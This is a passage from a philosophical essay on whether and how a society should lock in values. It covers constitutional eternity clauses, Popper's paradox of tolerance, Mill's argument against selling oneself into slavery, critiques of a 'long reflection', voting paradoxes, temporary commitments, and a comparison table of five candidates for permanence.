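It also protects things that free debate doesn't need. Lawyers generally read it as ruling out even a ceremonial king, yet people in Denmark and the Netherlands argue about politics freely under a monarch. France also has free debate without federal states. People who try to fix only the conditions for changing their minds are likely to include some of their other political convictions.

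Judges also have to interpret the clause. In 1970 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered an amendment that let the authorities tap people's phones without telling them or giving them access to a court. Five judges allowed it, and three thought it violated the eternity clause. In 2009 the court relied on the clause to limit the powers that Germany could transfer to the European Union, which did not exist when the drafters wrote the clause. The meaning of a permanent text can therefore still change, and some of the power that voters lose goes to the judges who interpret it.

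Article 146 may even offer a way around the eternity clause. Under it, the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The drafters included the original version because they considered the Basic Law provisional until Germany was reunited, and parliament kept a revised version in 1990. Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution could abandon democracy or human dignity, and the court left the question open in 2009. If it could, the eternity clause restrains only the people's representatives, not the people themselves. That would make it much easier to defend than the Corwin Amendment, which was meant to protect slaveholders from everyone who came later.

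### Giving up freedom freely

The Enabling Act is an example of a procedure being used against itself. The philosopher Karl Popper, who left Austria before the Nazis took over, discussed this problem in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His paradox of tolerance is that if tolerant people tolerate even those who are trying to destroy tolerance, tolerance will disappear.

Popper thought that silencing intolerant opinions would usually be unwise, though people often cite him to justify it. He opposed suppressing an intolerant movement as long as argument and public opinion can keep it in check. But he claimed a right to suppress it, by force if necessary, if its leaders refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen to arguments and teach them to answer with fists or pistols.

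Germany's Constitutional Court has not always been so restrained. In 1956 it banned the Communist Party, which had the support of about one voter in fifty and posed no obvious threat to anyone's ability to argue. In 2017 the court came closer to Popper's view when it declined to ban the NPD, a far-right party. It found that the NPD wanted to overthrow the democratic order, but that the party had no realistic chance of succeeding.

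*Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, another forum post, raises the problem of how to preserve meaningful free choice without first judging which things are meaningful. Popper's rule avoids much of this difficulty, because people with very different ideas of a good life can agree that someone has threatened violence. The rule helps less with a movement that never threatens anyone but teaches its children so thoroughly that they can't take an objection seriously.

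John Stuart Mill discussed a related case in *On Liberty*, in which a person sells himself into slavery. Mill generally opposed interfering with voluntary choices, partly because a person's choice is evidence that he finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself gives up every later choice, including any that would show he had changed his mind, so the sale defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require a person to be "free not to be free".

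A majority that votes to abolish voting does something similar to the man who sells himself. The case against the vote is stronger because, unlike his choice, it binds other people, including those who voted against it and everyone's children.

An eternity clause also takes away a choice, since it stops later people from setting up an absolute monarchy even if they all want one. They can still follow a would-be king's advice for the rest of their lives, but they can't oblige themselves or their children to keep following it after they stop wanting to. Each generation loses the power to end its successors' choices, but is protected by the same limit on its predecessors.

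Mill's argument is only against permanently giving up the power to choose. People can keep that power under many different constitutions, so the argument doesn't justify making a whole constitution permanent. Mill also mentioned Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal that agreements involving personal services should bind people only for a limited time. The equivalent for a society would be to let a government take emergency powers only if they expire.

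### Openness as one more moral view

Locking in only the conditions for revising values will not satisfy a believer who thinks the best life is one of faith that parents pass to their children untouched by doubt. A society that always protects doubt puts her ideal permanently out of reach. Its defenders have already answered one moral question by deciding that people should be able to revise their values, even though they say they are leaving such questions open. She can fairly say that theirs is just another moral view that favours its own permanence.

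A believer who wants to make her creed permanent is right that locking in only the conditions for revising values is itself a moral view, so its defenders shouldn't claim to be neutral. But they can point out that she loses less under their arrangement than they would lose under hers. In an open society, she can practise her religion, build schools and convert everyone if she can. The rules would allow the whole world to join her church and never leave, though they wouldn't guarantee it. Under a permanent creed, her opponents couldn't even publish their case.

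But she may want a guarantee, and openness can also harm her community in ways that its rules don't mention. Children who meet people of many faiths tend to see their own as one possibility among several, even if nobody criticises it. Some traditions survive mainly because it never occurs to anyone to leave, and they will do badly in a society where everyone knows how to.

The case for openness has to rest on substantive reasons, chiefly that we may be wrong and that we lack the authority to decide for people who can never reconsider the decision. Those reasons also apply to whatever rules we choose for protecting openness. The compromise is still coherent, but its supporters should fix as little as they can.

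### Who would protect the reflection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, thinks that even this modest aim would need a dangerous amount of power. His main argument, quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that many small local decisions push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to a change that would take enormous effort to reverse. For example, most American cities were rebuilt around the car without anyone ever voting for it. Hanson argues that preventing every change of this kind for centuries would require a world government, which would be far more intrusive than an agreement to prevent nuclear war.

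He also expects that people would get used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could then veto every proposal to end it, and it might never end. In his review of MacAskill's book, he adds that a power strong enough to promote reflection or limit competition between nations could itself entrench values, and complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this.

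One commenter replied that a long reflection could permit changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as it prevented those that are irreversible even in principle. But another comment pointed out that if we ignore the effort and coordination a reversal would take, it isn't clear that anything except extinction is irreversible. The proposed rule would then forbid almost nothing.

A better reply is to change what happens when people disagree. If ending the reflection takes three quarters of the vote, 26 percent of voters can keep it going forever. Requiring three quarters to renew it every twenty years would instead let 26 percent end it. The renewal rule removes Hanson's veto, but it also helps anyone who is impatient to settle the galaxy. No rule can make the reflection both hard and easy to end, so people have to decide whether it would be worse to abandon it too early or to be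 unable to escape it. Since the guardians would hold most of the weapons, people should probably worry more about being unable to escape.

Another possibility is to have no single guardian. Schliesser thinks people can have a plurality of values without permanent war if they have institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity. Powers that can stop each other from conquering the world could also stop each other from fixing its values. But they might be much worse at enforcing a common rule, such as a ban on claiming other solar systems.

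MacAskill has since taken this danger more seriously. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, from the same series as *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he warns that a single project to build AGI could create an extremely powerful body and make autocracy more likely. He prefers plans that spread power among several democratic countries or among organisations within one country. Hanson's objection still applies to any plan that needs somebody to hold back change everywhere at once.

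### Procedures that decide the result

Even honest guardians would have to choose a procedure, and the procedure can determine the result. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered a simple example in the eighteenth century. In one version, three equally large groups vote on how to treat farm animals.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalists | Keep the present law | Better conditions | Ban farming |
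| Reformers | Better conditions | Ban farming | Keep the present law |
| Abolitionists | Ban farming | Keep the present law | Better conditions |

The abolitionists prefer the present law to better conditions because they fear that reform would ease people's consciences and delay a ban. Two of the three groups prefer the present law to better conditions, two prefer better conditions to a ban, and two prefer a ban to the present law. If people vote between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. So although every vote is fair, whoever decides the order of the votes decides how people will treat animals.

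Less formal rules have similar effects. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war and commerce, for all their faults, punish people who misunderstand the world. If a long reflection removed these pressures, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because believers shame anyone who rejects them. MacAskill's own rules could also conflict. He would treat migration as evidence of which societies are better, but even a good country would have to turn people away once it reached its maximum population.

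The argument about competition is only partly convincing. Understanding metallurgy helps a society win wars, but there is no obvious reason why understanding justice should. The argument does show that protecting people from competition so that they can think is not neutral. *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a deeper problem: people may be bad at philosophy and also bad at noticing this, in which case more time would not guarantee better answers.

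These problems are serious if the procedure's verdict is final, but much less so if people can vote again, or if several societies use different procedures and compare the results. If every procedure leads to the same answer, that is some evidence for it, but if they lead to different answers, nobody should make any of those answers permanent.

People may also want to replace the procedure itself. The legal philosopher Alf Ross saw a logical obstacle to this. If a constitution allows changes only by procedure P, and people use P to replace P with Q, the authority of Q seems to depend on a rule that Q contradicts. Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, saw no contradiction, because P is valid until the change and Q is valid after it. Hart's answer seems right, and countries do amend their rules of amendment.

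The practical danger is greater than the logical one. Suppose a constitution can be amended with 60 percent of the vote. A 60 percent majority could then raise the requirement to 95 percent, and a later majority of 94 percent could not lower it. Unlimited power to amend the procedure therefore includes the power to end revision, but a ban on amending it would preserve any mistakes its founders made in designing it.

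One way to avoid both is to require that any change to the procedure satisfy the new rule as well as the old one. People who wanted to require 95 percent support in future would then need 95 percent support now. Requiring a delay can also help. In Sweden, parliament must normally approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so a party that won by frightening voters has to face them again when they may have calmed down.

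### Steering without choosing a destination

Some recent proposals try to guide the future without saying where it should end up. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill coins that word for a stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even though nobody yet knows what such a future would look like. He compares it to travellers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where to go but can still climb to higher ground and look around.

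The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which has a poor record, and with what Popper called piecemeal engineering, dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks the piecemeal approach won't be enough as AI far more capable than humans arrives, because many huge problems will come at once and people will need some way to rank them.

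He borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want, and suggests that societies have them too. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that help a society steer well, such as helping people to reflect and structuring debate so that better arguments win over time. *Why Viatopia is Important* quotes a fuller description of a state in which many moral points of view can flourish and many futures are still possible.

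People with very different values could accept much of this list. It is least neutral on its most important condition, that better arguments should win, because a conservative and a liberal who both accept that condition may disagree about which arguments have been winning lately. MacAskill also wants these structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so viatopia still faces the lock-in paradox.

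His proposal for temporary commitments is more definite. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after twenty years. If AI has sped everything up, the limit could instead be an amount of computation. He cites Jefferson and the modern success of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network. The countries that created it began with interim agreements. After five years they started to negotiate permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

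He thinks temporary rules are especially suitable for questions where nobody yet knows what the right decision would look like, such as the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space. These rules suit the compromise well because they bind people long enough to cooperate and then require them to think again, but they offer less protection against a movement willing to wait twenty years.

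AI developers already face a small version of this choice when they write down the values they want their systems to have. Anthropic says in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that it expects to revise the document and that parts of it may later look deeply wrong. But it also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties or seize illegitimate and extreme power, and tells Claude to keep to these limits even when arguments against them seem compelling. OpenAI has published several versions of its Model Spec since 2024. Users and outside developers can't override its highest-ranking rules, but OpenAI can rewrite them. Both companies have avoided making their present views permanent, but they have kept the power to revise them mostly for themselves.

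### Five candidates for permanence

Before locking anything in, people should ask how confident they are in it, how bad it would be if they were wrong, and whether later people could still discover and correct the mistake. The table applies these tests to five candidates, assuming that people may still criticise the permanent rule unless the rule itself forbids this.

| Candidate | Confidence | Harm if it is a mistake | Could later people discover the mistake? | Could they correct it? |
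|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on slavery | Extremely high | Small | Yes | Not lawfully, but they could extend the ban |
| Free speech | High for criticism of those in power, lower for other cases | Moderate | Yes | In part, if only the core is permanent |
| Democratic voting | High for removing rulers peacefully, lower for any one system | Moderate to large | Yes | Usually, by voting |
| A religious creed | High among believers, low among others | Very large | Hardly, if doubt is forbidden | No |
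| Maximising happiness | Low to moderate | Possibly almost everything of value | Perhaps not | Probably not |

A ban on slavery is the strongest candidate for lock-in, though it is a moral conclusion rather than a procedure. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that the ban is a mistake and a 2 percent chance that people would bring slavery back if they could. A permanent ban is then better unless wrongly forbidding slavery would be about twenty times as bad as wrongly restoring it, and it is hard to see how it could be. The worst likely error is that the ban is too narrow, so its drafters should let later people add to it. The ban also protects everyone's ability to take part in deciding what else should change.

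Free speech is different because its value depends heavily on where its limits are. Germany punishes people for denying the Holocaust, while the United States generally does not, and reasonable people defend both approaches. Nobody should lock in either one permanently. The freedom to criticise the government and its official morality is a much better candidate for lock-in, since without it people might never learn that some other permanent rule was a mistake.

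Voting can correct its own errors, though sometimes very slowly. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one to keep women from voting in national elections, and in 1971 they voted by about two to one to let them. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men voted as late as 1990 to keep women out of cantonal politics, and a federal court had to overrule them. If no outside authority could have overruled the canton, its women would have had to wait longer. So there is a good case for permanently guaranteeing that rulers can be removed peacefully, but a poor one for permanently fixing who can vote.

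A believer will object to how the table treats her creed, because she thinks abandoning it could deprive people of eternal life, which is worse than any harm the creed might do if it were false. But members of rival churches can say the same about their own creeds. A creed that forbids doubt also fails the last two tests, whatever the stakes. If it were false, the people living under it would lose the means of finding out, and would teach it to their children in the belief that it would save them.

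Maximising happiness may be the most dangerous goal to lock in, because people could carry it out completely. If they turned all available matter into beings that felt constant pleasure and did nothing else, and friendship or knowledge turned out to matter too, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. A society that merely gave happiness great weight could discover that it had been wrong and correct the mistake. Someone who is fairly confident that happiness is the only good can work for such a society without giving up anything she is sure of, and she can keep trying to persuade others.
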